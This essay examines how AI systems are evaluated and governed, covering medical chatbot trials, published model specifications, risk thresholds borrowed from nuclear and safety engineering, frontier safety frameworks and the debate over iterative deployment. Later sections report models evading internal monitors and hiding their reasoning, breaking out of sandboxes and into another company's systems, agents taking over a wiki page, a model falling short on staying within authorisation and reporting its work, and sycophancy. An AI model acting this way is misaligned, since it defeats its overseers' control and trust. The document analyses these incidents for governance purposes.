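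### Chatbots and medical decisions

A system that passes tests on its own can also fail when people use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this in a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain each one. Each participant imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

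When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions, with the control group's odds of naming a relevant one 1.76 times as high.

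In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, well below 94.9 percent, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, people began with only part of the necessary information. Participants were also almost no better than chance at picking the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct, and participants' final lists were 38.7 percent correct. The models' advice was inconsistent too. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage in nearly the same words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

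Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted this. They picked 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. The models usually passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80 percent while its users scored below 20 percent. The researchers also replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results on naming conditions were unrelated to the real ones. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) offers an explanation for the exam result. Exam questions start from an orderly case, so they don't test the work a doctor does to turn a patient's complaint into one by interviewing the patient.

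One limit of the study is that the participants were acting, and someone with a real headache may describe it better or worse. The more serious limit is that Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. The GPT-6 model that did so well in Arabic also scores 98 percent on MedQA. Bean and colleagues expected such gains and said it was unclear whether they would help real users. MedQA scores can hardly settle the question now, because they have almost no room left to improve.

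The best evidence from 2026 suggests that developers can repair much of the damage by designing for a specific job. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini. One answered users' health questions, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four questioned the user before settling on a diagnosis, using either a doctor's standard list of questions or questions the model chose. Among participants who later reported a diagnosis from a clinician, the four interviewing chatbots were about 28 percent more accurate than the one that only answered questions. They were also more accurate than clinicians who read the same conversations but couldn't ask questions of their own.

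This is good evidence that a chatbot can draw out the symptoms that Bean's participants left out, but it doesn't show that people can pick the right diagnosis from the chatbot's suggestions. Breda and colleagues counted a case as correct if the right diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five, and Bean's participants had trouble choosing from a list of two. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Rittner and Wulczyn, 2026) left that choice to professionals. Patients at an academic medical centre talked to Google's AMIE system as part of an urgent care appointment and discussed its suggestions with their clinician. The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90 percent of cases. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that AMIE improved care.

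Professionals are prone to this problem too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered dermatological questions with a model's help, without being told that some of its answers were wrong. The help made them more accurate overall but also led them to trust some of the wrong answers. So in the intelligence office, even the linguist who rechecks a call should probably hear it before reading the model's translation.

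An October 2026 study shows how much easier testing becomes with a stated use. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* offered 5,960 American adults either a chatbot with minimal instructions or one of two versions of an agent built to help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Because the job was specific, the researchers could define its steps beforehand and have clinicians grade each one. The clinicians found the specialised agents more comprehensive, better matched to each patient, and about as safe as the plain chatbot. Users of the agents more often said they felt prepared. That is a weak outcome, and the researchers would have learned more by finding out what happened at the appointments. But they had agreed on what counted as success, which the makers of an all-purpose chatbot have not.

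### Published behaviour specifications

Developers do publish some requirements for general-purpose models. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts between them and handle risky requests. It has a few hard rules that no user can override and a larger set of defaults, such as being truthful and objective, that users can change. Similarly, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude and is used in training it.

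OpenAI and Anthropic first published guidance for their models' behavior after their products were in use. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* dates the first Model Spec to May 2024. Khlaaf listed Claude among the models in commercial trial in March 2023. Anthropic published its original constitution in May 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), and replaced it in January 2026, partly because Claude had struggled to apply the old instructions to new situations. Either company may have trained its models on unpublished guidance earlier, but outsiders had no published guidance to hold the earliest products to.

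These documents state only some of the required attributes. "Don't mislead the user" applies to both the memo and the translation, so anyone who catches a model breaking it can call that a fault. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives this as one of the Spec's purposes, since a public target helps people tell a bug from a feature. It also explains that the Spec usually describes behaviour zero to three months ahead of what current models do. That is sensible for a training programme, but it bases requirements on what models can do, whereas engineers usually base them on the intended use. For example, the engineers of an infusion pump set the permitted error by what the patient can tolerate, regardless of what their current pump can achieve.

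OpenAI also measures how well its models comply with its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short test conversations covering 225 points in the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each response from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o, from 2024, complied 72 percent of the time. GPT-5 Thinking, grading itself, scored 89 percent, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87 percent, a drop small enough to be chance. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they haven't weighted the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise in real use. The prompts are also simple, everyday ones, and none is designed to trick the model.

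The test can establish little about any one rule because its 596 conversations are spread over 225 points, so each point gets two or three. Even if a model passes all three, the upper bound on its failure rate for that point is 63 percent by the exact calculation. The suite is good for comparing models across the whole document, which is how Guo and Wolfe recommend using it.

An outside audit, *SpecEval* (Ahmed, 2026), tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published statements and found inconsistencies of up to 20 percent, even when each developer's own model was the judge. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the constitution.

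Even if a model complied perfectly with either company's document, most of the table of attributes would still be blank. A model could be honest, polite and careful about its uncertainty and still be bad at Arabic dialects. OpenAI says the Spec describes only the model, while the product also includes things like memory and monitoring. The intelligence office could not learn from either document how often the model will miss a threat in a noisy call, or whether the service will be running at three in the morning.

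The buyer would have to write those requirements. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, leaves open whether companies that build on or deploy a model should publish their own specifications, with evidence that they meet them. An intelligence office could hardly publish its tolerance for missed calls, but it could record the figure and show it to whoever approves the system.

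## Risk thresholds: how much harm is acceptable and who decides

An intelligence office can learn how often a model misses a threat by testing it on the office's own calls. More testing won't determine what miss rate is acceptable, so someone still has to decide that.

Engineers distinguish risk tolerance from risk thresholds. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk people are willing to bear. It is a value judgement, and people can hold one without putting a number on it. A risk threshold turns that tolerance into a limit that triggers action. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) expresses the limit as a likelihood paired with a severity. For example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point.

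A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to break into well-defended software without human help, at which a developer must add safeguards. The definition doesn't include how likely harm is, so a developer can test whether a model has crossed the threshold without knowing who will use the model or what they will attack.

A company with a risk threshold estimates the risk of releasing a model and, if the estimate is above the threshold, adds safeguards and estimates again. Most other industries work this way. A company with a capability threshold instead tests what the model can do and applies extra safeguards if it crosses the threshold. Koessler and colleagues recommend choosing a risk threshold first, using it to set the capability thresholds, and then relying mostly on the capability thresholds, because testers can measure capabilities much more reliably than risk.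 They would use the amount of computing power that went into training, which the EU AI Act counts, only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

An example with invented numbers shows how a company could get from one kind of threshold to the other. Suppose a developer decides that its model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands. Its analysts guess that ten groups a year would attempt such an attack with the model's help, and that an unprotected model would raise each group's chance of success by one percentage point. If safeguards deny that help to a share *s* of the groups, the added yearly risk is about

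10 × 0.01 × (1 − s)

Without safeguards, the estimated risk is 0.1, a thousand times the threshold of 0.0001. To meet the threshold, the safeguards must stop 99.9 percent of the groups. The developer can then require safeguards that strong for any model this helpful to attackers. But if only one group a year would try instead of ten, stopping 99 percent would be enough, and the analysts have little basis for choosing between those two numbers. Koessler and colleagues found that companies had mostly asked whether a capability could cause a catastrophe and gave little attention to how likely one was, which can make a capability threshold needlessly strict.

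### Precedents in engineering

The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed one of the best-known pairs of risk limits in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (1981). He set an upper bound of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year among a million people, which he took to be about the risk people accept in everyday life. He gave designers a much lower target of 10⁻⁸ to leave room for error, since engineers could estimate a plant's risk only by analysing its design. He also wanted a plant's running costs to include compensation for people living nearby.

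Starr's abstract also gives the lower figure as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, and Khlaaf and Myers West quote it that way. This doesn't match 10⁻⁸, which would be 0.01 deaths per million. The per-million figure is probably the error. Solomon and Nelson (1982), in *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, a review for RAND, record Starr's goal as 10⁻⁸ and describe the gap between his limits as a factor of 10,000. Starr also described his target as about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone. Lightning, floods and storms kill very roughly one American in a million each year, and a hundredth of that is 10⁻⁸.

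Solomon and Nelson compared about 90 proposed criteria for nuclear safety and found little agreement. The proposed limits on core melts ranged from 5 in 10 million to 4.5 in 1,000 per reactor per year, and experts who differed by orders of magnitude could offer equally plausible reasons. Solomon and Nelson thought this roughly 10,000-fold gap might cancel any benefit of having a numerical limit.

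The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its own safety goals. According to the NRC's official history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, its advisers asked for numerical goals in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, and drafted a trial set the next year. The commission held two workshops with industry, universities and public interest groups, invited public comment, tested a version for two years from 1983, and issued the final policy in 1986. Under the 1983 version, the risk that a reactor accident promptly kills an average person living within a mile must not exceed 0.1 percent of that person's risk of dying in any other accident. All accidents together killed roughly 1 in 2,000 Americans each year, so the limit was about 1 in 2 million a year.

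Khlaaf and Myers West present nuclear power as a model of democratic deliberation about risk, and the NRC's process supports their view. But American power reactors had been running since 1957. For most of that time, according to the NRC's history, regulators judged plants safe enough without directly asking how safe that was, and nobody had a method for estimating a reactor's overall risk until 1975. Starr, in *Social benefit versus technological risk*, saw this as the historical norm, with society finding acceptable risks by trial, error and correction. Even before their risk was quantified, reactors had a stated purpose, a licence and conservative design rules.

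Engineers who build protective equipment, such as emergency shutdown systems, use a more routine kind of threshold. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, each with a permitted range of failure rates:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if always in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
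| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The required level follows from a risk threshold. Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously once every ten years, and the threshold is one explosion in 20,000 years. The relief system can then fail at most once in 2,000 emergencies, so it needs level 3. For software, the standard mainly prescribes development and checking methods, which become more demanding at higher levels. This partly answers Khlaaf's objection that counting random failures won't uncover design flaws.

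Many industries use two risk thresholds. A risk above the upper one is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, and a risk below the lower one requires nothing more from the operator. The operator must make any risk in between "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which usually means adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it was worth. ALARP comes from British workplace law. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

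ALARP gives operators a reason to keep improving, though critics call it vague and blame it for excessive caution. In 1980, the NRC's advisers tried to make the trade-off between cost and safety precise by tentatively proposing that a plant should spend up to $1 million to avert a delayed death from cancer and up to $5 million to avert an early death.

### One in a million, among a billion users

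Suppose a chatbot kills one in a million of its users each year, perhaps through bad advice about drugs. That is a small risk for any one user. Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators set their limit on an individual's risk at one in a million a year, apparently because they copied it from one another. But if a billion people use the chatbot, it kills 1,000 of them a year. About 8 million people in a population that size die each year anyway, so nobody would notice the extra deaths in the mortality statistics, and the developer would have to look for them.

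The total number of expected deaths matters in deciding how much to spend on safety. If a safeguard costing $100 million a year prevented half the deaths, it would cost $200,000 per life saved, well below the NRC advisers' 1980 figures even before adjusting for inflation. Under ALARP, the developer would have to pay for it. A company with 10,000 users and an equally dangerous chatbot would expect one death in a century and could not justify the same safeguard. A threshold based only on individual risk would treat the two companies alike.

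Engineers often use "societal risk" more narrowly to mean the chance of a single event that kills many people. Suppose another model kills nobody in ordinary use, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills a million of the billion people. Expected deaths are again 1,000 a year, and each person's risk is again one in a million. Many people would still consider this worse, since a society can absorb scattered deaths more easily than the loss of a city.

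Regulators commonly set separate limits for events that kill many people, but they agree much less on these limits than on those for individual risk. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable frequency ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. The NRC's advisers wanted to give large accidents extra weight by applying a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2 as an exponent to the number of deaths. An attack that kills a million people would then count as much as nearly 16 million scattered deaths. Solomon and Nelson objected that if analysts properly count a disaster's indirect harms, such as those from evacuation and clean-up, the extra weight counts them twice.

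### What frontier developers use instead

AI companies have focused their risk thresholds on catastrophes. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They could define the thresholds by a model's abilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or where the model is used. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published policies based on abilities, and most of the companies that followed did the same.

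OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets risk thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. A model reaches "Critical" if it opens an unprecedented route to such harm, in which case OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. An internal group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

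OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also requires the harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy. A chatbot that killed 1,000 scattered users a year through bad advice would probably fall outside the framework. The framework sets no limit on smaller harms, though OpenAI has other policies for them.

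OpenAI's definition of severe harm also determines which abilities it tracks. Its original 2023 framework covered persuasion, but the 2025 version removed it. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition and that it would deal with the problem through usage rules and misuse investigations. That is consistent, but a company that can choose its own definition of harm can also choose which of its products' effects to measure.

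The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gives no number. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the 2025 version clearly better than the old one but criticized it for mostly omitting how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. In the biological example above, safeguards that stop 90 percent of attackers would leave a hundred times as much risk as safeguards that stop 99.9 percent, and a company could describe either as sufficient.

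Anthropic's policy, first published in 2023, sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), with stricter safeguards at each one. In May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which include stronger protection against theft of the model and filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The threshold for these safeguards was whether the model could give significant help with these weapons to people with basic technical training. Anthropic had not established that it could, but applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule this out. A threshold written in advance should work this way when the evidence is unclear. However, shortly before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by the most sophisticated insiders.

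In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. It argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others carried on. The company still restricted the release of Claude Mythos that spring, but outsiders could no longer hold it to a promise to stop.

### OpenAI's "Critical" model

OpenAI's framework treated a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had listed the safeguards it would need for the High level. It had not yet specified those for Critical, and had written only that it would halt further development until it had, and that it expected to update the framework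 before any model reached that level.

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It was already dealing with a July incident in which another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, a hold on its largest planned training run, and new monitoring that added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covered. It also acknowledged the need for an approach that went beyond the existing framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that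 a rewrite was under way.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, using the conditions from April 2025, and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and turned an ordinary user's access to an operating system into full control. OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning.

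OpenAI initially limited the use of Astra for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with wider access to follow through a programme for defenders. It trained the model to refuse more requests for help with attacks. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick it into helping, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring software checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that this might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

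OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It was better at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and when testers told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found that Astra was less inclined to break safety rules, which may well matter more. Still, the company was relying partly on monitoring, which had become a weaker safeguard.

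Whether OpenAI kept to its framework depends on the meaning of "halt further development". Its posts describe delays and partial pauses, but some smaller-scale work on Astra continued during them. The company could reply that the halt applied only until it had specified the safeguards, and that the continued work ran under stricter controls. But it took weeks to define the new requirements, and it restarted a large training run that it had paused only on 28 August. Either way, it wrote the standard for a Critical model in the same few weeks that it was preparing one for release.

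The threshold did affect OpenAI's decisions. The company had described the dangerous level of ability more than a year earlier, told the public when a model came near it, and accepted costs and delay. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reported that the company had held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and now used safety cases and required a safety review at each stage from training to release. But OpenAI has not published an estimate of the probability of severe harm from Astra, or the probability at which it would withhold the model. The 91.5 percent figure can't replace such an estimate, because an attacker can try again after a refusal, while monitoring may catch some of the attempts that get through.

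### Before or after the model exists

Companies that set thresholds late do so when refusing to release a system is most expensive. They have already paid for the training, customers are waiting, and a rival may be about to release something similar. Koessler and colleagues argue that deciding in advance what risk is acceptable guards against motivated reasoning.

Competition can also loosen a threshold that a company set early. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions limit the exception, but the required level of safety still depends partly on the least careful competitor. Koessler and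 colleagues warn of a similar problem when companies estimate the risk their own model adds. If each company counts the systems it expects from its rivals as part of the background risk, each can behave recklessly on the assumption that the others will.

The argument for waiting to set thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the probabilities of harm well enough. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. A strict threshold based on bad guesses could block a useful model that poses little danger, and a lax one could make a reckless release look justified. Thresholds also give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Because of these problems, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions for now but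 not determine them. For example, a high estimate could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to commission more tests.

However, uncertainty about probabilities is a much better reason to delay estimating a risk than to delay setting a threshold for it. The NRC could decide that reactors should add no more than 0.1 percent to a neighbour's risk of accidental death without knowing exactly how dangerous any particular reactor was. A government or an AI company could likewise state today what yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack it would accept in exchange for a model's benefits. People could then argue about whether the estimates were honest. Regulators could make their own estimates, or require companies to have a different assessor estimate the probability of each step of the attack, so that no one assessor could steer the total.

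Ordinary harms are also much easier to estimate. The developer of a chatbot with a billion users could sample conversations about drugs, have pharmacists grade the answers, and learn within weeks how often the advice was dangerous. It would still need to find out how often people followed that advice, but this is a familiar kind of medical research. Frontier safety frameworks set thresholds for rare catastrophes, whose probabilities are hardest to estimate, and leave out common harms, even though a numerical limit on those would be easiest to enforce.

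People also disagree about who should choose the number. Khlaaf and Myers West would leave it to democratic institutions rather than technologists. Koessler and colleagues are friendlier to the companies' frameworks but also consider regulators the most legitimate choice. The European Union has so far taken a middle course. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers developers of the most powerful models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter must set out and justify their criteria for accepting a systemic risk, including measurable tiers and a margin for error, and must not go ahead with a model whose risks fail those criteria. The companies propose the acceptable level of risk themselves, so two signatories could accept different chances of the same attack.

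## The case for deploying early

Companies that sign the European code must say before release how much risk they will accept. Many developers doubt that anyone can judge this well before people have used a system. OpenAI has defended that view most fully, in a series of posts since 2023. Its policy, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release successive models early to learn from their use.

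The argument for this policy has five premises. If all five hold, a developer should release its models early and widely without waiting to specify their uses. The premises hold much better for some systems than for others.

### 1. Developers can't foresee real uses and failures in a laboratory

OpenAI first let outside developers build on its GPT-3 model in June 2020. About two years later, it reported that misuse often differed from what it had feared most. It had worried about propaganda campaigns, for example, but also had to deal with spammers promoting dubious medical products. OpenAI made a broader argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which discusses artificial general intelligence (AI systems that are generally smarter than humans). It wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made it very hard to plan without experience of real use.

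Drug companies can't foresee every side effect in a laboratory either, so they give a new drug to a few dozen volunteers, then to hundreds, then often to thousands, under a written protocol that defines harm and sets the conditions for stopping. Not knowing a product's effects is a good reason to test it on people, but a poor reason to release it to everyone at once. A defender of early release could rightly reply that volunteers would miss rare uses that a billion users would find, but ten thousand volunteers who could ask a chatbot anything would soon reveal the common ones. Anyone could have predicted some uses without a trial, such as asking a chatbot about drug doses.

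### 2. Early stakes are low, and developers can reverse the harms

OpenAI argued in 2023 that releasing weaker systems first would let people work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". A weak model can cause only limited damage, and a company that runs the model on its own computers can change or withdraw it within hours.

In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged that the dangers of deployment might outweigh the benefits at some point, and said it would then change its plans significantly. It did not say what evidence would show that this point had been reached. The essayist Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), compared this to ExxonMobil promising to do whatever environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison became less fair later that year, when OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness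 Framework, which named some dangerous levels of ability. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) added that the company might limit some future models to trusted users, or release only tools that an AI had developed. But by September 2026 OpenAI was releasing a model that it rated Critical for cybersecurity, so the premise that the stakes were low no longer applied to its newest products.

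Whether a developer can reverse a harm also depends on the kind of harm. Withdrawing a chatbot does not help a patient who has already taken the wrong dose on its advice, and nobody can recall model weights that people have downloaded. Habits can also be hard to undo. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

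### 3. Developers will notice failures and correct them

OpenAI's 2023 post recommended "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". The company can read its logs, hear complaints and update a model for everyone at once, whereas a carmaker can't fix a faulty brake that way. It has sometimes moved quickly, withdrawing an excessively flattering version of ChatGPT within days of its release in April 2025.

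However, staff notice only the failures that appear in the data they look at. Users complained loudly about the flattery, but if someone follows bad advice about a drug and dies, the conversation stops, and in the logs it looks like one that ended well. To find such cases, the company must first decide that they are failures and then look for them.

A developer may also notice a failure and not disclose it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, mentions evidence that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed this. OpenAI could still learn from such an incident, but its customers, competitors and regulators could not.

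Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model fell slightly short in staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will accept a commercial cost to correct a fault. But its staff found this fault before release by comparing the model with an existing standard, so the case supports early testing more than early deployment.

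### 4. Society adapts better to small steps than to one large one

OpenAI's 2025 post says the company once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap but now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. If progress is continuous, experience with the current model is the best preparation for the next one, and holding a model back makes the next step larger. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, argues that society has to contend with each successive level of AI ability, and that this takes time. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) applies the idea to regulation, proposing minimal new rules for most deployments of AI at roughly 2025 levels of ability. It adds that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them.

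The case for deploying early assumes that each release is a small step, which is doubtful. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, but that some of OpenAI's systems might differ greatly from their predecessors (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), counts several past releases as plausible jumps, including GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1. He worries most about a future jump at which safety methods stop working just as failures become more dangerous. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), expects the next few years to bring jumps at least as large as the recent ones if the current path continues.

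Early release can also speed up the changes society has to adapt to. Mowshowitz describes ChatGPT as a "starting gun" that set off a surge of interest in and spending on language models. OpenAI's release let people get used to chatbots sooner, but it also left them less time before stronger models arrived. He still supports iterative deployment of current models with proper precautions, if developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

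### 5. Delay costs benefits and defences

Delaying the release of a useful system deprives people of its benefits, and those people are hard to identify. Suppose that the chatbot that kills 1,000 of its billion users a year also saves 3,000 a year by sending people to hospital in time. If the developer holds it back for six months to halve the deaths it causes, 1,000 more people die during the delay than if it had been released. Waiting would save more lives than releasing it at once and improving it later only if the same improvement took more than two and a half years to arrive after release. This example favours early release, but the conclusion depends heavily on how quickly the developer corrects its product.

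A more recent argument is that better models are needed for defence. Pachocki calls this the strongest reason to continue training much smarter models quickly. AI systems are becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, and he thinks defenders have little time to secure critical systems with the best models available. The Pentagon makes a military version of the argument, in which the danger is that a rival adopts AI faster.

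Kahn calls this reasoning circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. It isn't quite circular if other developers will build dangerous systems anyway, but then it depends on that prediction, which every developer can make about the others. Pachocki himself warns that the need for defences must not become an excuse for recklessness, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

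Finding flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power stations is a task with known users and a known setting. A developer can give a model to the people who do that work without giving it to everyone. The need for defences is therefore a reason to deploy quickly for a specified use, but it gives little support to a general release without one.

### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI traces iterative deployment to GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that it announced in February 2019. The model could write a page or more of coherent prose, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company would withhold the full model because people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. The company instead released a version about 8 percent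 as large. It called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

Many researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an open letter in the AI magazine The Gradient, asked the company to publish the whole model. In May, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release. It published a version about a quarter of the full size and shared larger ones with partners who studied misuse. It published a half-size version in August. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the process, explains that OpenAI released the model in stages so it could use findings from smaller versions to decide what to do with larger ones.

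OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019 and summarised what it had learned. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the half-size model's 6.72. Middlebury Institute researchers showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detection software caught about 95 percent of the model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

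In its 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that its staff had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power because they mistakenly expected a sudden leap to AGI. Iterative deployment was part of the company's newer view that progress is continuous.

Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research and co-written the 2019 announcement, objected that this rewrote the history. In a reply Nolan quotes, he said none of the caution rested on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He argued that OpenAI was already practising iterative deployment when it released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. His larger complaint was that the 2025 account put the burden of proof on people raising concerns. He thought it treated their concerns as alarmist, so that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them", and a company without such evidence would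 keep shipping. He called this a very dangerous attitude towards advanced AI.

The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage. They discuss fake news, impersonation and spam, and don't mention a sudden leap to AGI. But he makes the plan sound slightly more settled than it was. OpenAI first withheld the model and announced staged release only three months later, which MIT Technology Review reported at the time as a revised stance. OpenAI's position has since moved closer to his. Altman still calls the concern about GPT-2 a "misplaced worry", but says it led the company to discover iterative deployment.

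The release turned out to be harmless as far as anyone could tell, which suggests that OpenAI had overestimated the danger. That does not by itself mean the caution was misplaced. OpenAI learned that the danger was smaller partly by releasing the model in stages, which delayed access by nine months to a model that few people outside research had a use for. A developer that took harmless outcomes alone as proof that precautions were unnecessary would come to regard every successful precaution as a waste.

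Brundage's charge is also about who has to produce evidence. A hospital can refuse an infusion pump without proving it dangerous, because the manufacturer has to show that it is safe. Under the rule Brundage feared, critics would have to prove that a product is dangerous even though the company selling it owns the logs, test results and incident reports.

### The gap between internal and public models

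A newer argument for early release comes from people who worry a great deal about AI. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a June 2026 post by the AI Futures Project, argues that safety advocates may cause harm by holding finished models back from the public. The project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads quickly to superintelligence.

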